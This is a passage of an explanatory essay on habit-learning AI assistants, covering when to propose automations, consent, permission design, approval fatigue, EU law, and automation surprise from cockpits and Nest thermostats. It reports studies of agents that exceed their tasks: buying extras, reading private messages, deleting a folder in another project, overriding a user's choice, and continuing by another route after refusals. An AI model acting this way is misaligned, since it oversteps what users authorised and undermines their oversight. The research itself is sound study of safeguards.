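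The students took about 35 seconds to absorb each response from the tool that waited for requests, and 19 or 20 seconds with the other two. Several students felt more efficient with unprompted help, but the choice of tool made no significant difference to project time, which averaged about 17 minutes. Judging by the 19 or 20 seconds, the 15 seconds allowed for a question in the earlier heating calculation seems realistic, if a little low.

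Pu and colleagues logged 398 unprompted interventions. Students made use of 53%, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive enough to dismiss or reverse. Much depended on the moment:

- **After pasting several lines of code**, students took up 73% of the interventions.
- **After running the program**, they took up 67%. They had just seen the result and often wanted to know what had gone wrong.
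- **After writing a comment**, they took up 69%, but some students wrote comments as notes to themselves and disliked having the tool treat them as instructions.
- **After finishing a block of code**, they ignored about half. Many of these messages only acknowledged the work and asked whether the student needed anything else.
- **After a pause of at least 30 seconds**, interventions worked poorly. Pu and colleagues had expected an idle moment to be a good one, but the students said they were usually thinking hard.

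The last result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which suggestions appeared after only five seconds of inactivity and most students liked them. The form of the help may explain the difference. A list of one-line suggestions at the side of the screen is easy to leave for later, while a chat message offering help seems to call for a reply.

For a habit, the equivalent of running the program is finishing the routine by hand. Someone who has just turned the heating down, or sent a client report on Friday, is done with the task and still remembers how they did it. Proposing the automation an hour earlier would interrupt work on the report, while waiting until Monday morning would interrupt something else, and by then the sender might not remember why the report went out late.

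This is an extrapolation, because both experiments used students, lasted less than two hours per person, and concerned help with the code on the screen, and no participant had to decide on a rule that would still be running in a year.

### Scoring assistants on silence

Benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can tell when to make a proposal. One of them, the Proactive Agent Research Environment, also counts how often an assistant makes one. GPT-5 made proposals more often than Claude 4.5 Sonnet (28.1% of turns versus 12.8%) but achieved the user's goal less often (37.4% of runs versus 42%). Gemini 3 Flash matched Claude's success rate but made about 50% more proposals.

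Nathani and colleagues also found that the simulated user sometimes gathered more information instead of immediately accepting or rejecting a proposal. It did so after 17.8% of Claude's proposals and 74.7% of Gemma 3 4B's. In a typical case, the assistant proposes a meeting when the user has seen only a shortened notification and has to open the email to judge the proposal. Horvitz's reading delay addressed the same problem in 1999. When the user sought more information after a proposal from Claude, about two thirds of the runs reached their ten-turn limit before the user decided, so an early proposal often had no effect.

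Every scenario in that benchmark contains something useful for the assistant to do. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also includes moments when the assistant should do nothing. It builds 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymised social-media interactions and adds messages, calendars and chatbot conversations. The assistant receives a user's history up to some point, with no request, and must decide whether to send a message. In some tests it has no reason to. In others the user is going through something sensitive, such as a bereavement, and the assistant should not bring it up. Others contain signs of a possible mistake, as when someone with a flight from New York's JFK airport asks about train tickets to Newark, which has a different airport.

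| Model | Silent when there was no reason to write | Silent about a sensitive event | Correct about a possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, searching the history | 89.4% | 60.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, reading the full history | 85.2% | 61.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5, reading the full history | 47.2% | 49.7% | 12.5% |

GPT-5.5 sent far more unneeded messages than the other two and was hardly any better at catching mistakes. Suppose an assistant considers messaging someone 20 times a day and has a good reason only once. At these rates, GPT-5.5 would send about ten unneeded messages a day and Claude Opus 4.8 about two. Newer models may do better, but even two a day would be a lot for an assistant that proposes standing rules, because few people have more than a handful of routines to automate.

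Both benchmarks leave out much of what makes proposals tiresome. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may not capture fatigue or multitasking. A high score suggests that a model can recognise a useful moment for a proposal, but it doesn't show that a person would still welcome the messages months later.

### What a proposal should contain

A good proposal begins with one line that the user can judge at a glance, as in Chen and colleagues' design. For the heating, this could be "Turn the heating down to 17°C at 22:30 on weekdays?" For the client report, it could be "Prepare a draft of the client report every Friday?" The user can open either one to see the details:

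| Part | Heating | Client report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 22:30, Monday to Friday | 15:00 every Friday |
| Action | Lower the heating from 20°C to 17°C | Put this week's figures into the report and save the email as a draft, for you to check and send |
| Evidence | You did this between 22:15 and 22:45 on 17 of the last 20 weekdays | You emailed this report on 11 of the last 12 Fridays |
| Scope | Heating only, until 31 March. If you turn it back up, it stays up for the night | Drafts only, for this client and this spreadsheet, until the end of the quarter |
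| Preview | A chart of tonight's temperatures, and a list of the three evenings when you left the heating on | This Friday's draft, with a warning that one column hasn't changed since last week |
| Ways to say no | Not now; not this rule; no more heating suggestions | Not now; not this report; no more email suggestions |

A proposal should give exact values for the trigger and the action. It should also state the most extreme setting in words, not only in a chart, because the woman who kept turning her thermostat down from 83°F had accepted a schedule without noticing its highest temperature. An editing screen like Google Home's helps too. Four of the eight ThermoCoach households that adopted a schedule edited it first, and their edited schedules were still more efficient than their old ones.

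The evidence helps people decide whether to trust the suggestion. ThermoCoach's users found its schedules more credible when they recognised their comings and goings in them. Evidence also helps users spot what the assistant has missed. Someone who reads that the house is "empty from 9:00 to 17:00" may remember that their pet rabbits are still there. ThermoCoach never asked about pets, although 25 of the 36 interviewed households had them, and Yang and colleagues recommend asking.

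If the assistant promises a saving, it should later report whether the user got it. One participant chose the schedule with a projected saving of 10% and said he wouldn't believe the figure until he saw his actual consumption. Comparing two monthly bills wouldn't show how much the schedule saved, because the weather changes too, so Yang and colleagues suggest simulating how the rejected schedules would have performed under the same conditions. An assistant can run a similar simulation before it asks, by applying the proposed rule to the last 20 weekdays and listing the evenings when the rule would have been wrong. For the heating rule, those are the three evenings when the user left the heating on. Seeing them may remind the user of a reason to refuse the rule or add an exception.

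Chen and colleagues' results give only mixed support for previews. Students used the preview often, but the version without it scored higher on both output and preference. The preview showed changes to code, which students could test within seconds, but nobody can test a client report by sending it. For the report, the draft is the best preview, and the sender will see at once whether the assistant has used the right figures.

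Declining a proposal should take as little effort as accepting it. LookOut accepted "no", "not now", "nah" and "go away" as refusals, and treated closing the email the same way. The assistant also has to respect the answer. A student in Pu and colleagues' study described a tool that asked who should write a line of code. The student offered to write it, but the tool replied that it would write the line itself and went ahead.

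Most people who don't want a suggestion will ignore it rather than refuse it. Students in Chen and colleagues' experiment could add a suggestion to the conversation or delete it, but they deleted only six in total and left far more untouched. An assistant should therefore treat an unanswered proposal as "not now".

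## Whether the user's yes amounts to consent

Suppose that on 1 October someone taps yes on the proposal to lower the heating at 22:30 on weekdays. The rule then runs about 130 times before it expires on 31 March. Whether the tap authorises the hundredth run as well as the first depends on what the person understood, what they agreed to, whether they felt able to refuse, and whether they can still change their mind.

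### Four conditions of valid consent

Consent is usually considered valid if it is informed, specific, freely given and revocable. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, uses much the same test. The Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR bans pre-ticked boxes* (2018) gives the regulation's definition of consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and the law firm White & Case adds that people must be able to withdraw consent easily. The GDPR applies this test to the use of personal data, but the test also works for automations.

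Informed consent requires the user to know what the rule will do, which a short description may not reveal. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. In one of their examples, a person approves an ordinary-looking command to build a program, and a malicious component then reads the person's private login key. Similarly, a user who approves "Send the weekly report to the client" may not know that the address is a mailing list that the client's competitors have joined.

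Specific consent covers only what the user agreed to. Agreeing to have the heating set to 17°C at 22:30 does not cover changes to the hot water, and agreeing to automate one client's report does not cover another client's.

Consent is not freely given if the assistant repeats a proposal every night until the user gives in, or if refusing the rule means losing other features. Users may also feel pressure to agree at work, as the sender of the client report might if their manager chose the assistant. White & Case advise employers who rely on EU employees' consent to consider whether it is really free.

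A person can revoke consent to the heating rule with one tap, if they remember the rule exists. Revoking consent to emailing the report stops only future emails. This is another reason to have the assistant prepare drafts, which the sender can still reject.

A yes that met all four conditions at the start weakens over time. By February a baby may have arrived, or the client may have replaced the person who receives the report. The user didn't know about these changes when agreeing, and the assistant may not know about them either. With an end date, the assistant has to ask again, and a short summary of what the rule has done since October would make the user's second answer better informed than the first.

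### Yan's experiment with three kinds of permission

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people use such permissions. In August 2026, 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. In the other seven, the assistant went beyond the tasks by trying to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

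One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight through and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven excess actions. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

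| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Rules written in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. Among randomly assigned participants, the gap with case-by-case approval was larger, at 25 points.

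The rules blocked so little because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The "never" rules stopped 31 excess actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The assistant asked participants about the other 199, and they approved 133, which made up most of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group.

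Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the rule-writers answered fewer questions than the people who approved every action. The explanation also can't be that the rules removed the people most likely to refuse. That could raise the approval rate in the last row of the table, but the row above counts every excess action, including those the rules blocked. Perhaps someone who has written "ask me before spending money" takes the question as a sign that the rule is working, and relaxes. The automatic-review group had heard that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which may have made them more cautious. Yan's experiment can't test either idea, because the three designs differed in several ways at once.

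Participants also didn't always stick to what they had said earlier. Before the simulated day, they judged eight general examples, such as an assistant that reads private messages without being asked. The rule-writers were later asked about 56 excess actions of a kind they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24. Yet they felt as much in control as the other groups. A designer therefore can't use a feeling of control as evidence that the permissions match what people want.

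### What the experiment says about learned routines

Asking lets the user decide, but they may still approve a rule they don't want. This matters most for rules that do the most harm when they run unwanted. In the earlier calculation for a rule whose unwanted runs lose the user 200 minutes each, asking was worth 44.75 minutes, assuming the user rejects the rule whenever they don't want it. If they approved 40.3% of unwanted rules, as the first group did with excess actions, asking would be worth about 4 minutes. At the rule-writers' rate of 66.8%, it would be worth −22 minutes, and the assistant would do better to leave the habit alone.

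Those figures probably overstate the danger, because an action that exceeds a request may still be welcome. In every group, more than 80% of participants approved the call to the airport, and some of them may well have thought it was a good idea. Yan measured excess against the assigned task rather than against what people wanted. By that standard, everything a habit-learning assistant does unasked is overreach, even lowering the heating for someone who is glad it did.

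The experiment is indirect evidence about routines for other reasons. None of the 18 actions was a habit of the person judging it, and nobody stood to lose real money or privacy. The rules covered broad categories, and people wrote them without knowing which cases would come up. "Ask" is a sensible answer to "May the assistant spend money?" when the money could go on a necessary taxi or an unwanted lounge pass. A proposal to lower the heating at 22:30 names one action and shows the user's own record, so people may be more willing to decide in advance. The session took about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether people still stand by a rule months later.

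But broad categories don't explain everything. Both actions involving private information were excessive, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only ten of the 35 rule-writers chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Designers who offer "ask me each time" as the comfortable middle option should expect most people to choose it, and the assistant should tell users roughly how many questions they will get.

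### Predicting the answer from earlier answers

Yan suggests that an assistant could look for patterns in a person's answers and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, exploring software that predicts the person's answer and often doesn't need to ask. They showed about 200 people an imagined assistant's requests for personal data, such as a booking tool's request for a passport. People could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". A model then predicted each person's remaining answers from their earlier ones and from those of people who had answered similarly.

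The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of cases in which it was most confident. A program that always predicted a grant would have been right about 69% of the time. Without any record of a person's decisions, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than that. With answers about one to four earlier tasks, it reached 77.7%.

The test also left out the hardest cases, in which people had asked the assistant to check with them again, much as Yan's participants did. These made up more than half of people's answers, but the test included only "always" and "never". In 15.2% of the cases where a person had said "never", the model wrongly predicted that they would grant permission. That error rate might be tolerable for sharing someone's taste in films, but not for sharing their passport.

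Even a model that predicted people's answers perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A model that learned from those answers would keep sharing the data, and would score well because its choices matched theirs.

A prediction of the user's answer can help an assistant decide which proposals to make or which option to list first. It can't replace the user's yes, because the user hasn't considered the case.

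Repeated approvals may also be weak evidence of consent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third of those 107 said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that software should not treat it as a wish to automate the decision. The problem is circular for a habit-learning assistant, because clicking "approve" can itself become a routine that the assistant detects.

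### Approval fatigue

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They also point to anchoring, the tendency to agree more readily with a suggestion that arrives before one has formed a view. Proposals to automate a habit usually arrive this way, because the user had not been thinking about automating anything.

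In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains why the share of testers who caught the danger fell from 17% to 5%. But about five in six missed it even early on, so asking fewer questions would not have been enough by itself. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, and people may look harder when their own files are. Anthropic was also arguing for its alternative, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

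Attention may also fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents may have improved, which would make the extra approvals reasonable. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habituation.

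For a habit-learning assistant, these results count mainly against asking before every run. A thermostat that asked each weekday evening would ask 50 questions in ten weeks. One question an evening is less tiring than 50 in a session, but nearly identical questions encourage people to answer without reading. Proposing a standing rule once avoids this repetition, though the user may already be tired of permission requests from other apps and agents when the proposal first appears.

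Fatigue also leads people to grant broad standing permissions. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. Zhong and colleagues found some form of automatic approval in 80 of their 290 reports. Someone who grants such a broad permission just to avoid being asked has agreed to much more than they had in mind.

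### Whether better questions restore attention

People may ignore permission requests because most of them are poor questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a request such as "Allow this action?", with no context, leaves the user essentially guessing. Fewer and better-described questions might get better answers. Anthropic's figures offer some support, since Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans it presents. Users may reject a plan because they want to change it, not because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

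*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of asking permission that describes more clearly what the user is agreeing to. Its program, ConLeash, sits between an agent and the tools it uses. When an agent tries to email a brochure, the usual dialog offers "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", and "Always Allow" covers every future email, to anyone, with any attachment. ConLeash instead offers several broader and narrower permissions, such as attaching files from one folder to messages for one recipient. It then allows any action within the chosen limits and prompts the user again when an action would exceed them. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, which override every permission.

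Sixteen people tried both the usual permission dialog and ConLeash's. Before the test, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" simply to make requests go away, and only three said they read requests carefully. With the usual dialog, they chose "Always Allow" in 13.3% of their decisions. With ConLeash, they chose a limited version of it in 46.3%, and because of these permissions they weren't asked about 41.9% of the agent's actions. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

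By contrast, Yan's participants left 81% of their rules at "ask". People seem more willing to commit when they are facing a real action and can see the limits of the permission. A proposal based on a learned routine meets both conditions. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different people, tasks and measures.

ConLeash clearly makes inattention less harmful, since a careless yes to one folder and one recipient exposes much less than a careless yes to all email. But it has not been shown to restore attention. Li and colleagues recorded which options people chose and how they rated the dialogs but, unlike Anthropic, did not report how often people caught a harmful request. Their study was also small, and they recruited some participants through departmental mailing lists.

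Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions in which developers had used agents, and marked 291 of the 1,435 actions as going beyond what the user had already authorised. An ordinary "Always Allow" would have let all 291 through. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer flagged six. That result is consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's test, because the reviewer checks for dangerous commands and most of the 291 were harmless in themselves. Checking whether an action is usually safe doesn't establish whether the user agreed to it. In one session, for example, the agent had permission to work on one project and deleted a folder in another.

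A good standing permission for the client report would therefore name the spreadsheet, the recipient and the kind of email, and the assistant would ask again before emailing anyone else. A permission for the heating could allow any change between 16°C and 21°C, provided the assistant reports it the same day. Both permissions should also expire, but ConLeash's rule language can't yet express time limits such as "for today" or "until the end of the quarter". ConLeash turned 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote into working rules, but failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos".

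The scope of a refusal needs to be as clear as the scope of a permission. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected those refusals. If a user refuses to let an assistant email a report to a client, and the assistant shares it with the client through a link instead, it has followed the wording of the refusal but still done what the user wanted to prevent.

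### What the law requires

The GDPR sets a strict standard for consent. Its explanatory text, reproduced in Deceptive Design's *GDPR Recital 32*, says that "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" do not amount to consent. It also says that an electronic request must be clear, concise and "not unnecessarily disruptive", so a company can't meet the standard by showing people constant dialogs. Clifford Chance's *Pre-ticked boxes are not valid forms of consent under the GDPR* (2020) describes two cases in which the EU's Court of Justice read the consent rules strictly. Planet49 ran an online lottery with a box already ticked for the user. Orange România, a phone company, had contracts in which its staff had ticked the box for the customer.

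This rule covers the processing of personal data, which for a habit-learning assistant mainly means recording and analysing what people do. It doesn't cover turning down a radiator. If an assistant announces a heating rule and starts it unless the user objects, treating silence as agreement to a cooler house doesn't in itself break the GDPR's rules on consent. But the assistant couldn't treat the same silence as consent to start logging when the user goes to bed. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for that logging, and Clifford Chance recommend relying on another where consent is doubtful and the law does not specifically require it. A company might argue, for instance, that it needs the data to provide the service the customer signed up for.

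Article 22 of the GDPR usually has little relevance to automated habits. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Lowering the bedroom temperature falls far short of that threshold, and an ordinary client report would rarely meet it. The article could matter if the habit involved judging other people. If a letting agent routinely turns down applicants below a certain income, and an assistant takes over the refusals, the applicants may have a claim. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented, but the agent's yes to the automation would not count as the applicants' consent.

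The article may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The European Commission proposed to recast it in November 2025, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped that change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that the wider package of GDPR amendments was still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026.

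Purchases fall under consumer law. Under the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, consumers do not have to pay for goods that a trader sends without an order, and their failure to reply does not count as consent. They are also entitled to a refund for optional extras that a trader added through a pre-ticked box. Both rules cover traders who act without permission. When a user's own assistant reorders coffee through the user's account, the trader receives what looks like a normal order, so these protections may not apply. They may not apply to travel insurance either if the assistant, not the airline, ticked the box.

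In the EU, a consumer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but not purchases of food that spoils quickly, such as a takeaway. In the United States, most states have adopted a model law on electronic transactions that allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. A user who lets an assistant buy things should therefore expect to pay for its mistakes, and a spending limit protects them better than relying on a refund.

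### People who never agreed

Most automations affect someone besides the person who approved them. In Yan's simulated day, the assistant wrote to a dinner host, a roommate and a colleague, and offered to read private messages that other people had written. Only the participant had a say in this. None of the permission studies above included the views of the other people affected.

Requiring consent from everyone affected would be unreasonable. People turn down shared heating and send emails every day without it, and automating an action doesn't by itself give others a veto. But people who do these things by hand often show small courtesies that a log may not record. Someone who walks over to the thermostat at 22:30 sees that a housemate is still up, and may ask whether they are cold. An automated rule lowers the temperature whether or not anyone is up. The housemate may not know the rule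 exists, and can't switch it off if only the account holder can open the app.

One person's yes is therefore not enough in a shared home. The thermostat itself should show that a rule lowered the temperature, and anyone in the house should be able to turn it back up for the night without an account. If someone keeps overriding the rule, the assistant should raise this with the household instead of treating the overrides as noise in the account holder's routine. It should also ask the residents to agree before it adopts a rule that is hard to override, such as locking the doors at midnight.

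Motion sensors that record when the account holder goes to bed also record when a housemate does. Under the GDPR, the account holder can't consent on the housemate's behalf. A private person who uses such a device at home is largely exempt from the regulation, but the company that collects the data is not, so it needs a legal basis for recording people who never opened its app.

Recipients have less protection than housemates because they can't see or override the rule. A client who receives a report every Friday will reasonably assume that someone has checked it, and may order stock or brief a board based on the figures. The sender can accept the risk of their own embarrassment, but not the risk of losses on the client's behalf. If the sender wants to stop checking each report, they should tell the client that the emails are automatic and name someone who will answer questions about the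 figures.

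## Acting without asking: how automation surprises people

When an assistant starts an automation without asking, people tend to discover it through its effects. They might find the living room cold at 22:45, or a client might reply to an email that nobody remembers sending. Researchers call it an automation surprise when an automated system does something its user did not expect or cannot explain. Much of the research comes from airline cockpits, where automation surprises even highly trained pilots.

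### Surprise in the cockpit

An airliner's flight management system can follow a planned route for most of a flight. It has many modes. In one, the pilot chooses a rate of climb and the system holds it. In another, the system maintains the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. Pilots select modes, but the system also changes modes by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or nears a safety limit.

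Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a common case. A pilot asks for a climb so steep that the airspeed goes outside the permitted range. The system switches modes to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb changes sharply although nobody has touched a control. The switch is sensible, but the displays make it hard to follow, and a pilot who doesn't know the rule can't predict it.

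Surprises like this happen when a system changes state without a command and gives weak feedback about the change, and the user misunderstands how the system works. Weak feedback also keeps the user from seeing what would correct the misunderstanding. The heating could surprise someone in the same way. If a rule lowers the temperature at 22:30 and the thermostat shows only a number, the person might conclude that the boiler is broken.

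Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. Among pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79% agreed, compared with fewer than half of the others. The pilots also described specific incidents, including 28 that involved the automation changing modes without a command from the pilot.

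In one incident, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. The crew didn't update the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the system took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

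Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. A home assistant that updates itself overnight could cause similar confusion.

Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to describe may have been the most likely to reply. Later surveys suggest that surprises are common but seldom dangerous. In the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998), 61% of pilots in the Asia-Pacific region agreed that automation still surprised them, but only 10% thought that automation had gone too far. For *Automation surprise* (2017), De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who each experienced about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of these surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. De Boer and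 Hurts blame complex systems and interfaces more than faulty thinking by pilots, so surprise is largely a problem for designers.

### Gaps that experts don't know they have

Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Few of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. But the flight also included unusual situations based on the problems from the survey, and there were several that most of the pilots failed to handle.

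- **Aborting the take-off.** Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort it at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling back the throttles and braking, but left out disconnecting the automatic throttle. At that speed, it would have pushed the throttles forward again.
- **Leaving the approach mode.** Once the aircraft had locked on to the signals that guide it to the runway, seven pilots knew no way to turn off the mode that follows them. Only three knew all three ways.
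- **Noticing a lost signal.** When the researchers cut the signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the right display. The main clue was that some markings had vanished from it.

Some pilots were surprised to find gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this", one said. Pilots can manage ordinary flights with a few familiar methods, so these gaps seldom show. The same could happen to someone who has had a heating rule for a year without an unusual evening. Asking them what the heating will do if they come home at 23:00 would be a better test than asking whether they understand the rule.

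### More automation and harder recovery

Automation can also leave people less able to cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on it. Each experiment compared systems with different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine takes over later steps, such as deciding and acting, or leaves the person less to do within a step.

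The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated that ranking with people's results. A correlation of 1 would mean results always rose with automation, and −1 would mean they always fell.

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | −0.34 |
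| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |

More automation helped people in normal conditions and made their work feel somewhat lighter, but they knew less about what was happening and recovered less well from a breakdown. The correlation between automation and recovery was much stronger, at −0.90, in experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose the action. But apparently only two of these experiments measured recovery, so the exact figure means little.

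An assistant makes the same shift when it stops pointing out a routine and starts performing it. If automatic heating breaks down after a winter of use, taking over is easy because anyone can turn a dial. Taking over the client report is harder. If that automation fails in October, a sender who hasn't opened the spreadsheet since spring may have to rebuild the report in an afternoon.

Asking first would not prevent this, since people can lose practice under a rule they approved. But a user who approved the rule at least knows it exists, so they have some idea of what has stopped working. The experiments don't measure how much that helps, because they varied what the machine did, not whether the person had agreed to it.

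It is also unclear how well the results apply outside the laboratory, since most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and found no support for the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed in that study while the automated support system kept working, so the study didn't test what happens when people lose the automation. They add that the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. But they concede that few studies have tested real operators in complex settings.

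### The thermostat and the visiting daughter

Long before learning thermostats went on sale, a researcher named Mozer installed adaptive systems in his own home and lived with them for several months. Yang and Newman's *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* describes his account of this Adaptive House as a rare early look at living with such technology. Mozer concluded that an adaptive home has to teach its occupants how it works, so that they know what to do when part of it fails. As the researcher, he started out knowing far more about the system than most occupants would.

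Yang and Newman studied ordinary buyers of a similar technology, the Nest thermostat. In 2012 they interviewed 23 people from 19 American households that had one, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. The Nest took about a week to learn its first schedule and kept revising it afterwards. It treated the house as empty after about two hours without movement. Owners had chosen a thermostat that learns, but they hadn't approved each change it made. They could see the schedule on the thermostat or in an app if they thought to look.

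One owner was pleased with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to visit, and the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat, which had no record that they had a guest, learned the lower setting as something they would want every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it", he told the researchers.

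The motion sensor caused trouble too. A man working at home noticed that it was getting hot and found that it was about 80°F (27°C) inside, because the Nest had registered the house as empty. He turned the feature off, but was so unsure whether this had worked that he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours. A week later he found that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was out. He regretted turning the feature off, but after that one surprise he didn't trust it enough to turn it back on.

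Owners managed the learning in different ways. After a week of playing with the settings, one erased the whole schedule and from then on made at most three adjustments a day, to give the Nest less to learn. Others checked the schedule regularly and deleted settings they didn't want. One programmed his schedule by hand to keep the Nest from learning from relatives who often forgot to adjust the temperature before going out. But corrections could cause new problems. The owner who had erased his schedule later found that the Nest had stopped learning after he deleted some temporary settings. He never found out why and assumed it was his own fault.

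Even so, most owners liked the Nest. They praised its clear display and the ability to control it from a phone. One woman had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than adjust it. Nine people said the learning feature remembered their settings well enough, and eight said it didn't work well. Many of the satisfied owners kept regular hours or steady temperatures, which made their settings easier to learn.

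Owners also valued the Energy History, a record of when the heating and cooling had run. One man saw that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day, so he raised the setting by one degree, and it then ran for six or seven. The weather may explain part of the drop. Yang and Newman attribute most of the energy savings owners reported to choices like his, not to the automatic features.

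The study covered the first version of the Nest. In 18 of the 19 households, a man was in charge of the thermostat. Many participants worked in software, so the owners were unusually well prepared to use it. If they struggled to understand what the thermostat had learned, people less interested in technology would probably find it harder.

### What carries over from the cockpit

The Nest owners' problems had the same elements as the pilots'. The temperature changed without a command, the thermostat gave little explanation, and people acted on wrong guesses about how it learned. The differences between a cockpit and a home affect how often surprises happen and how much harm they do.

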